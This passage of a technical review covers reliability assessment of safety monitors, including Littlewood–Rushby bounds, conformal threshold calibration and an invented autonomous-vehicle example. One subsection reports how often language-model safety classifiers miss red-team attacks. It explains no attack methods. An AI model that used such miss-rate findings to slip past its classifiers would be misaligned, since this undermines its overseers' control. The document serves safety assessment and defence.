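The value for *C* comes from *claim limits*, which are the lowest failure probabilities that assessors will accept, however good the evidence. British assessors commonly set a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, and guidance for the British nuclear industry recommends 10⁻⁵ for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be a plausible estimate for common causes alone, but they use 10⁻⁵ so that *C* also covers any other link between the assessor's beliefs.

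A claim limit quickly becomes the largest term. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through the same example with 10⁻³ for *PB*, and the total falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Further work on either channel cannot bring the total below 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby offer two interpretations. Perhaps engineers should distrust claims of much lower failure rates, especially if they rest on tiny probabilities for common causes. Or the method may be too crude for such systems, because *C* combines real common causes with links between beliefs.

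They regard the Airbus A340 fuel emergency as essentially a common-cause failure, because one mistaken idea about how to judge a fuel computer's health led to faulty requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

### Failures per hour and false alarms

At Sizewell B, demands come from the reactor, and both channels respond to them. A monitor's demands come from the failures of the system it watches, so Littlewood and Rushby repeat the proof for a very short interval of time. The failure probability of A becomes a rate, and the result is

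accident rate ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*.

Here *F* is the number of dangerous failures the monitored system has per hour, and *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that causes misses. *M* is the hourly rate of accidents caused by mechanisms that the system and the monitor share, such as a sensor.

This formula has no *C*. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor's beliefs about *F* and *P* can plausibly be independent, because a complicated system built to detailed requirements has little in common with a simple check taken from the safety case. *M* affects the sum in the same way as *C*, but engineers can reduce it, for example by giving the monitor its own sensors.

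The corresponding formula for false alarms is

false-alarm rate ≤ *M*₂ + *F*₂ × *P*₂.

*P*₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms, *F*₂ is how often it would raise them if it had such a fault, and *M*₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms. *F*₂ can be much higher than *F*, so Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a false alarm has serious consequences, the assessor may need a *P*₂ as low as 10⁻⁶. If failure-free tests show that *F*₂ is around 10⁻³, a *P*₂ of around 10⁻³ may be enough.

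The formula leaves out the false alarms that even a perfect monitor raises when its property is poorly chosen. Suppose the vehicle's monitor has a 2 in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that would make the vehicle brake needlessly every ten hours. On average, this adds 20 false alarms per million hours. The widest corridor in the earlier example produces 20,000 false alarms in the same time, even when the monitor has no fault.

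### Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts

The formulas with capital letters use mean values, but assessors often have confidence bounds instead. Littlewood and Povyakalo proved a rule for combining these, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻⁴. The claims multiply to 10⁻⁸ and the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

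The rule works because the product can exceed 10⁻⁸ only if at least one of the two numbers exceeds its limit. The chance that this happens is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, whether or not the assessor's beliefs about the channels are linked.

However, a confidence bound cannot replace a mean. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, an assessor is 95% confident that *pA* is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that *pB* is below 10⁻². The assessor can then be 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. But the mean of that probability could be as high as about 0.05, 500,000 times as large, because the two doubts may coincide, which would leave a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certain to be imperfect.

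The assessor needs further beliefs to get a better limit on the mean. If they are certain that *pA* is below 10⁻³ and *pB* is below 10⁻¹, the mean is at most 10⁻⁵. If they are instead certain that the mean of *pA* and the mean of *pB* are each below the corresponding 95% limit, the mean of the product is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### The vehicle's accident rate

Littlewood and Rushby's formula assumes that the monitor checks the right property. To include the property gap *u*, suppose that a hazard gets past the monitor if the property does not flag it or if the monitor is imperfect. The probability that at least one of these is true is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the *union bound*. Therefore

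accident rate ≤ *M* + *F* × (*u* + *P*).

The term with *u* is an extension not found in their paper, and their theorem does not justify multiplying *F* by just any estimate of *u*. Whether the property flags a hazard depends on the hazard, so *u* must be the fraction it misses of the hazards this controller creates. If the controller has particular trouble with children who run out from the pavement, an estimate of *u* based on pedestrians in general will be too small.

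The assessor now needs a mean value for each of the four quantities, all of them invented here:

- *M* covers the brakes and the lidar, because the monitor's perfection concerns only its design. In the earlier budget, brake failures and dirt caused 5 misses in 10,000 demands, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Suppose that a backup brake circuit and a lidar washer reduce this to 10⁻⁷.
- *F* is 10⁻³ hazards per hour.
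- *u* is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The medium corridor would have used up the entire limit of 1 miss in 1,000, so the designers switch to the wide one. To make its false alarms less harmful, the vehicle slows gently at first.
- *P* is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to the total of Rushby's figures for what can undermine a proof.

The accident rate is then at most

10⁻⁷ + 10⁻³ × (5 × 10⁻⁴ + 2 × 10⁻⁴) = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

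which is within the limit of 10⁻⁶. The fleet drives 3 million hours a year, so the operator should expect at most 2.4 accidents of this kind a year.

The result changes completely if the assessor can defend only the more cautious value of 10⁻² for *P*:

| Source of accidents | Per hour, if *P* is 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Per hour, if *P* is 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes and lidar, *M* | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Property gap, *F* × *u* | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
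| Imperfect monitor, *F* × *P* | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 106 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the lower value of *P*, the property gap accounts for more than 60% of the total. Certainty that the monitor is perfect would reduce the total only to 6 × 10⁻⁷, while halving the property gap would reduce it to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. With the higher value, the imperfect monitor accounts for nearly all of the total, which is more than ten times the limit. The vehicle meets its target only if *P* is at most 4 × 10⁻⁴.

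An assessor who cannot justify a figure below 10⁻² could again look for evidence that even an imperfect monitor rarely misses. A mean miss rate of 1 in 50 would bring the total back to 8 × 10⁻⁷, but relying on a miss rate would also reintroduce the dependence that the theorem avoids.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor's beliefs about *F* are independent of those about *u* and *P*, which may not be true. If the developers understood city traffic less well than they thought, the controller would create more hazards and the property would miss more of them. If the assessor is quite unsure, so that *F* and *u* + *P* each have a standard deviation equal to their mean, a correlation above about 0.29 between the two would push the accident rate over the limit. At the worst possible correlation, the rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

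Finally, the assessor must not mix means and 95% bounds in the formula. If testers count ten hazards in 10,000 hours, the natural estimate of *F* is 10⁻³ per hour, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.7 × 10⁻³. If the four values above were all 95% bounds instead of means, their 5% doubts would add up to 20%, and the assessor could be only 80% confident that the accident rate was below 8 × 10⁻⁷. To be 95% confident, they would need the four doubts to add up to 5%, for example by using a 98.75% bound for each value.

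## Assessing monitors that are themselves learned

The example vehicle met its target because the assessor could put the probability that its lidar monitor was imperfect at 2 in 10,000. Suppose the designers also want the monitor to detect when a child is about to run out from the pavement. No formula based on distances and speeds can predict which children will run, so the designers train a neural network on camera images to recognise when the controller is about to cause a collision. This may shrink the property gap, but nobody can claim that the network is probably perfect. With *P* close to 1, the bound *M* + *F* × (*u* + *P*) rises to about one accident per 1,000 hours. The controller alone creates hazards at that rate, so the bound shows no benefit from the monitor.

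The assessor therefore has to rely on a miss rate, measured on hazards that this controller creates.

### Nothing to prove the monitor against

Ferreira and colleagues note that developers of learned perception give a model examples instead of a specification, which makes formal guarantees unattainable. A learned monitor could still happen to be perfect, but a single miss caused by its design would show that it isn't, and learned monitors usually miss something in testing.

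The training examples also determine what the monitor can detect. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a failure predictor for a network that reads road signs. The method adds haze and blur to sign images at various strengths and measures the network's accuracy on each degraded set. In the paper's illustration, sets with accuracy above 70% are labelled for normal driving, those between 40% and 70% for a lower top speed, and those below 40% for stopping or handing over control. A second network then learns to predict the label from the image alone, because the correct answers needed to measure accuracy aren't available on the road.

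Each label describes a whole set of images, not a single image. Even if the second network predicted every label correctly, it would allow normal driving in haze that makes the first network misread almost three signs in ten, so better training would not close this property gap.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the intended approach. Another flags images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third flags values inside the network that fall outside the ranges seen during correct detections.

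The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of them, by missing the runway or outlining it badly. Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images. The rates below are recalculated from those results as shares of the network's errors or of its correct results.

| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of errors missed | Share of correct results rejected |
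|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 77% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 19.1% | 80% | 19% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 40.8% | 52% | 39% |

Rejecting a given share of images at random would catch about the same share of the errors. The check for unfamiliar images rejected 19% of images and caught 20% of the errors, so it did hardly better than chance. The check on internal values caught about twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Together, the three checks rejected 41% of images and caught 48% of the errors.

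Dario and colleagues chose simple techniques to illustrate each category, so these figures are not the best achievable. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

The same monitors gave very different results when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With medium defocus blur, the check for unfamiliar images rejected every image, including those the network still got right. With medium frosted blur, the network's error rate rose from 20% to 39%, but the check rejected 19% of images, the same share as without corruption, and missed 85% of the errors. Frosted blur evidently changes the four measured properties little.

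A cleverer detector would still have blind spots, though different ones. Any detector that accepts 99% of familiar inputs must accept some region of possible inputs. If a new kind of input falls entirely within this region, the detector misses all of it. Data about familiar inputs cannot rule this out, so guaranteeing a miss rate requires an assumption about what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

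Knowing both kinds of input exactly would not remove every difficulty either, because they may overlap. If *h*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* among hazards and *s*(*x*) is its probability among safe situations, then for any monitor

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ sum of the smaller of *h*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) over all inputs.

The miss rate and the false alarm rate must add up to at least the overlap because the monitor either raises an alarm on *x*, which adds *s*(*x*) to the false alarms, or stays silent, which adds *h*(*x*) to the misses. Suppose glare hides some pedestrians, making the overlap 1%. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.1% must then raise false alarms on at least 0.9% of safe images. At ten images a second, that is over 300 false alarms an hour. More training data would not lower this bound, but a second sensor might.

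### Why a high average score says little about rare misses

Developers often summarise a learned monitor's performance by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe situation. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

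Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.995 can be completely different in use:

- The first gives 0.5% of hazards a lower score than any safe situation, and ranks everything else correctly. To reduce its miss rate to 0.1%, the operator has to set the threshold so low that every safe situation causes an alarm.
- The second gives 0.5% of safe situations a higher score than any hazard, and ranks everything else correctly. It can catch every hazard with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

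In general, the AUROC guarantees only that the miss rate is at most (1 − AUROC) divided by the false-alarm rate. The AUROC would have to be at least 0.99999 to guarantee, on its own, a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two small image detectors on 4,306 images, with three ways of turning their output into an alarm score. The AUROC was between 0.990 and 0.996. With the standard score and a threshold of 0.5 for both, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Thresholds chosen for a 5% miss rate gave false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke. For a 1% miss rate, false alarms rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%.

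The steep rise comes from a few very hard images, such as one of a tiny fire on the horizon, that a detector scored zero. Only a threshold that sets off the alarm for every image would catch them.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Sandireddy chose these thresholds by *conformal calibration*, which bounds the miss rate without any assumption about how the network works. It needs a set of demands that played no part in training. For a target miss rate α and *n* such demands, the steps are:

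1. Run the monitor on each demand and record its danger score.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *k* = α × (*n* + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm at that score or above. If *k* is 0, always raise an alarm.

Suppose testers stage 300 demands for the vehicle's new monitor and want a miss rate of at most 1%. Then *k* is 3.01, rounded down to 3. If the four lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11, 0.19 and 0.23, the threshold is the third, 0.19.

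If the next demand comes from the same source as the 300, its score is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the demand only if that score is among the lowest three, which has a probability of at most 3 ÷ 301, or just under 1%. A poor network satisfies the same bound but raises more false alarms.

For a target of 1 in 1,000, the 300 demands are not enough, because *k* is 0.301 and rounds down to 0. The vehicle would have to brake all the time. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, proved that no method based only on the ranking of scores can do much better. For a target ε, the false-alarm rate must be at least

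1 − (*n* + 1) × ε,

which is 70% in this case. A useful bound of this kind therefore cannot be much lower than 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), and a target of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 demands.

### An average over calibration sets

Here 999 demands are enough, while testing an existing monitor took 2,995, because the two methods guarantee different things. The conformal bound holds on average over all the sets of demands that the testers might have drawn. Some sets happen to contain few hard cases, and these give a threshold that is too high.

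With 300 demands and a target of 1%, the resulting threshold has a 42% chance of a true miss rate above 1%, and a 5% chance of one above about 2.1%. If the operator installs the same threshold in 1,000 vehicles, a miss rate above or below the target will affect all of them. Luo and colleagues make a similar point about misses that occur together. They think the conformal guarantee can reassure an individual driver, who will rarely need more than one warning, but may mean less to a company with a large fleet.

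Testers who want high confidence in the threshold they actually have can use the same ranking with a smaller *k*. The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, which Sandireddy mentions but did not test, picks *k* so that the miss rate stays below the target with a chosen probability. With 300 demands, a target of 1% and 95% confidence, *k* is 1, so the threshold falls from 0.19 to 0.04. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the two methods compare as follows:

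| Calibration demands | Threshold for the average bound | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | None, always brake | None, always brake |
| 999 | Lowest score | None, always brake |
| 2,995 | Second-lowest score | Lowest score |
| 10,511 | Tenth-lowest score | Sixth-lowest score |

The numbers in the last column match those for testing a finished monitor, because five calibration demands fail a threshold set at the sixth-lowest score. At the minimum, high confidence requires about three times as many demands. Luo and colleagues give a much higher number, proportional to 1 ÷ ε², because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.5 million demands for this target.

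The average bound is the natural one to use in the formula for the vehicle's accident rate, because that formula uses mean values. An assessor who has to state a confidence level needs the stricter threshold instead.

### An average over demands

Both bounds also average over different kinds of demand. With the standard score and a target of 5%, Sandireddy's detectors missed less than 1% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, but 8.2% and 8.6% of those that showed only smoke. The easy images offset the hard ones in the average, although faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

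Testers can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of demand and use the lowest, which satisfies every target. But for a limit of 1 in 1,000, each kind needs its own 999 demands, so ten kinds would need 9,990. The lowest threshold may also cause many more false alarms.

The proof also requires the calibration demands and the next real one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Ten images of one pedestrian, for example, are not ten exchangeable demands. Luo and colleagues point out that the real demands may be related to each other, as long as each is exchangeable with the calibration set. Several misses could therefore happen in one bad scene without violating the bound.

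The requirement is hard to meet for the vehicle, because collecting 999 real hazards would take about a million hours of driving, and staged hazards may not resemble real ones.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, avoided this problem by working entirely in simulation. Their monitor warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft's sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity. Nobody knows the aircraft's exact characteristics before the flight, so it is hard to specify which present states will lead the aircraft to exceed this limit. The researchers calibrated the monitor separately on each of ten sets of 50 simulated unsafe runs and tested on 500 runs. The measured miss rate stayed below the target. With 50 calibration runs, the lowest useful target is about 2%.

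Feldman and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, which gave fewer false alarms than the learned score. Designers who can write down even part of the property should probably use that part, and they can still set the threshold by calibration.

An assessor also has to check which error a conformal bound covers. Developers of failure detectors for robots often calibrate on successful runs, so that they need no examples of failure. The bound then limits false alarms but not misses, as in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025). The latter reports that its predictor caught 91% of failures in tests, but this rate isn't guaranteed. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for the size of the calibration set and so describes its error level as approximate.

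### What verifiers prove about neural networks

A trained network is a precise mathematical function, so a tool can prove specified properties of it. Such a property usually covers a region of inputs around a known example. For an image, the property might be that the network's answer stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255. The tool calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

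Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that seven such tools tried to solve. Some examples are:

| Network | What the tools had to prove or refute | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | The certificate holds for every state within set limits | 1,000–4,000 |
| Sentence filter | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class | 4,000 |
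| Aircraft collision avoidance | Ten properties of the advice to turn | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | The class survives changes of 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 |
| VGG16 image classifier | The class survives changes to one or more pixels | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks in the competition, and the tools did not solve every problem. Even the largest network is small compared with Llama-3.1-8B, a modest-sized language model with about 8 billion parameters.

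The sentence filter is the closest to a learned safety monitor. Its developers turned each sentence and many rewordings of it into 30 numbers each, then drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The tools had to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the same class. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

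To derive a miss rate from proofs like this, an assessor would need to know how often real hazards fall within the verified regions. Camera images of hazards almost never do, since a new image hardly ever matches an old one to within 1/255 at every pixel. In one set of problems, the region covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof is some evidence that the network is not erratic, but nearly all of the miss rate must still be estimated by testing.

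The safety certificates, by contrast, depend on only two to six measured quantities, so the tools can check every state within the limits, as they would for a written rule. A claim of probable perfection may be reasonable again if the model of the physical system is right.

A proof depends on the verification tool being correct, and these tools make mistakes. The winner solved 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition with no incorrect results, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by finding a counterexample. Three other tools together gave 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool that samples inputs and doesn't claim to prove anything. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another. They hope future tools will produce proofs that others can check.

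### Learning a model of the risk

Developers can also learn a model of how the situation evolves and calculate the risk from it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with *hidden Markov models*, in which the system moves between states with fixed probabilities and the monitor receives only noisy observations of the state. One test case is an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway.

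If all the probabilities were known, a monitor could calculate the chance of a collision in the next few steps from the observations so far. Skurka and colleagues call this the *ideal monitor*. No other estimate from the same observations has a smaller average squared error, but the ideal monitor can still miss a hazard that its sensors show poorly.

Their method learns each probability as an interval that narrows with experience. Suppose the interval for a waiting pedestrian to step into the road starts at 1% to 99%, with the weight of ten observations. After 90 pedestrians, of whom nine stepped out, the limits are

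(10 × 0.01 + 9) ÷ 100 = 9.1% and (10 × 0.99 + 9) ÷ 100 = 18.9%.

After 990 pedestrians, of whom 99 stepped out, the interval runs from 9.9% to 10.9%. The monitor reports the highest risk that the intervals allow, so if it brakes at a risk of 15%, it will brake for this pedestrian after 90 observations but not after 990. As long as the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor.

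Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, so the learned monitor converges to the ideal one. The theorem requires the developers to know the true set of states. It also doesn't bound the difference between the learned monitor and the ideal one after a given number of samples, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

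In experiments with up to 2,161 states, the learned monitor usually missed fewer hazards than the ideal monitor but raised a few more false alarms. Two methods that learn directly from observations did worse, though one of them, which used conformal prediction, was designed for systems without randomness. In one test case, using single estimates of the probabilities instead of intervals understated the risk in almost half of the runs.

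When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the state variables, the theorem no longer applied, and the monitor sometimes understated the risk in one case, a game of snakes and ladders. With 10,760 states, every method's output was far from the ideal monitor's, and a run with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The intervals are therefore a cautious way to use limited data for a small, well-understood system, but nobody can list the states of a city street as confidently.

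### Measured rates for language-model classifiers

Developers of safety classifiers for language models rely on measured rates. Their false-alarm figures are fairly informative because harmless traffic is plentiful. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of use, and this figure reflects the real operational profile, at least for that month's users.

A monitor with a low average false alarm rate can still raise false alarms often for some users, such as chemists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's original paper, reports false alarms on 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on these questions and resisted attacks equally well, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous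 chemistry.

Miss rates are much harder to find. OpenAI's biological safeguards had a miss rate of 6.5%, which is 65 times the vehicle's limit, and Claude Code's Auto Mode missed 8.4% of the recorded attacks that Sistla and colleagues used. Both figures are for attacks that people chose to write or record, and nobody knows how these compare with the mix of attacks in real use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four classifier systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per thousand queries. This is a sensible way to rank systems that faced different amounts of testing, but it is not a miss rate. Many of the queries, such as harmless questions and failed attempts that the model would have refused anyway, were not demands on the classifier, and a single vulnerability may let through any number of later requests. To estimate a miss rate, testers would have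 to use a judge independent of the classifier to identify the exchanges in which the model gave dangerous help, then count how many of those the classifier let through.

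## Reassessing the monitor when the system, its surroundings or its attackers change

A classifier's miss rate holds only for the language model whose answers it was checking. If the developer retrains that model, its dangerous answers will be different, and the unchanged classifier may catch a larger or smaller share of them. The vehicle's braking monitor has the same problem when the developers retrain the controller.

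### Why coverage belongs to a pair

A monitor judges a situation together with what the monitored system did in it, so two controllers that behave differently on the same streets present it with different cases. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, conclude that one cannot define a monitor's coverage without specifying what it monitors. In principle, a new controller could move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, depending on whether its remaining errors are of kinds the monitor misses or catches, though Popov and Strigini think the extremes are unlikely. An old estimate is still not useful for a new system unless the assessor can argue how far off it might be.

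Sometimes there is a good argument that coverage measured in tests should also hold in normal use. For example, testers can measure how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same mix, which produces more faults of the same kinds. Testers who plant software faults can't rely on this argument, because the planted faults may not resemble the real ones. Similarly, if the vehicle's testers created hazards by adding noise to the steering, they would measure only how well the monitor handles noisy steering.

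Popov and Strigini also identify the only kind of improvement certain not to make the whole system less safe. The new version must correct some of the old version's failures and never fail where the old one succeeded. Retraining a neural network rarely guarantees this.

### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. Their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, and they saved it at five stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was ordinary code that used lidar to track objects ahead and braked when one was too close for the car's speed.

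The researchers gave the car 150 routes, each at four levels of traffic and with four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each run with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. Coverage was the share of crashes that the braking prevented.

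From stage 2 to stage 5, the results changed as follows:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor | Change with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
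| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

In default traffic, the stage 2 controller would have crashed 50 times in 100 km, and the monitor prevented 38 of those crashes. The stage 5 controller would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor prevented between 16 and 17. Training removed 21 crashes per 100 km, but the monitor then prevented about 21 fewer, so the monitored car still crashed about 12 times per 100 km.

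An assessor who measured coverage at stage 2 and reused the result at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is too large to be chance. With at most 600 crashes per traffic level, it is about seven standard errors. The 18% rise in crashes is less certain, at roughly 1.6 standard errors, though the monitored car did worse at all four traffic levels. The monitored car was still safer at stage 5 than at stage 1, and at every stage the car was safer with the monitor than without it.

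Terrosi and colleagues say their result shows that the effect exists, but that their numbers do not apply to real cars. Their car was so immature that it crashed every few kilometres, and they followed only one course of training. In their set-up, the monitor could prevent accidents but never cause them. They conclude that safety arguments cannot assume such surprises are rare, and that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. No replication seems to have been published since.

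### Retraining the example vehicle's controller

With the original controller, the bound *M* + *F* × (*u* + *P*) on the example vehicle's accident rate came to 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose retraining halves *F*, the rate of hazards, to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. An assessor who changes nothing else will calculate 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. But suppose the property gap *u* has risen from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. The bound is then

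10⁻⁷ + 5 × 10⁻⁴ × (2 × 10⁻³ + 2 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,

which is above the target of 10⁻⁶.

A larger *u* does not always make the vehicle less safe. The old controller created 1,000 hazards per million hours, and the monitor's property failed to flag 0.5 of them on average. If retraining had only removed hazards that the property flags, the new controller would create 500 per million hours, with the same 0.5 unflagged. *u* would double to 10⁻³, but the bound would fall to 7 × 10⁻⁷. In the example, however, unflagged hazards doubled to one per million hours, so the new controller must be creating some unflagged hazards that the old one did not. Perhaps it has learned to drive closer to parked cars, where people step out without warning.

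The four terms do not all need the same work after retraining:

- *P*, the probability that the monitor is imperfect, carries over if nobody has changed the monitor and its inputs stay within the range that the proof covers. A controller that drives faster than the specification allows for would break this condition.
- *M* covers accidents caused by the brakes and the lidar. It should fall if there are fewer hazards, so keeping the old value is usually cautious. The assessor should check whether the new controller wears out the brakes faster or drives more in spray.
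- *F* has to be measured again. In 10,000 hours of driving, testers can now expect about five hazards instead of ten.
- *u* has to be measured again, on hazards that the new controller creates.

The last of these requires the most testing. To meet the target, *u* can be at most 1.6 × 10⁻³, and showing this at 95% confidence takes 1,871 hazards, all of them flagged. Because the improvement has made hazards rarer, collecting that many would now take 3.7 million hours of driving, longer than before. Testing the accident rate of the whole vehicle directly would take only 3 million hours. Developers who retrain every few months will have to collect most of their hazards in simulation, which makes the results less certain.

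The false-alarm rate also needs reassessing. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation with twice as many vehicles, it rose from 0.4% of time steps at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5. A learned monitor with a conformally calibrated threshold also loses its guarantee, because the old controller's hazards are not exchangeable with the new one's.

### When the vehicle itself changes

Retraining the controller leaves the physics behind the monitor's rule alone, but new tyres, a heavier load or worn brakes do not. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a small vehicle steering between ten obstacles. Its monitor, called a shield, replaced any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The shield kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance,

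*m* × *v*² ÷ 2*F*ᵇ,

where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* its speed towards the obstacle and *F*ᵇ its maximum braking force.

When Stolz and colleagues weakened the brakes or added mass without updating the shield, the vehicle began to collide with obstacles. With a quarter of the original braking force, it needed four times the stopping distance that the shield allowed. Updating the shield with the new values eliminated the collisions at every setting they tried. With weak brakes, the updated shield intervened more often.

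This repair was easy because the simulator supplied the true mass and braking force. On a real vehicle, an inspection or a check during operation, such as ModelPlex's comparison of successive sensor readings, has to detect that the brakes have weakened.

### How much old evidence is still worth

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. It says that reusing test results from one version of a learned component for another is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what changed inside the component.

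If only the surroundings change, the assessor can keep some of the evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to an unchanged self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. Their assessor starts with two beliefs:

- For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
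- The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4%. If the car also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, the confidence rises to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would raise it. Further winter evidence has less and less effect, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the car fails more often in summer than in winter.

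Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An assessor could try the same reasoning on a retrained controller, but would need good grounds for believing that the whole vehicle is no worse than before. The controller's own record would not be enough, as the stage 5 controller of Terrosi and colleagues shows.

### Learning from the vehicles in use

Once the vehicles are on the road, each decision by the monitor can be used as evidence if somebody can tell whether it was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, say the operator has to record the monitor's version, its inputs and output, and the driving conditions. If neither the monitor nor anything else intervenes, the next few seconds show whether the monitor should have acted. If the monitor brakes, a safe stop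 does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it. The result depends on their model of the other road users.

Salako and Muhammad also show that an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach a far too optimistic conclusion if the log records that the monitor failed but not whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm.

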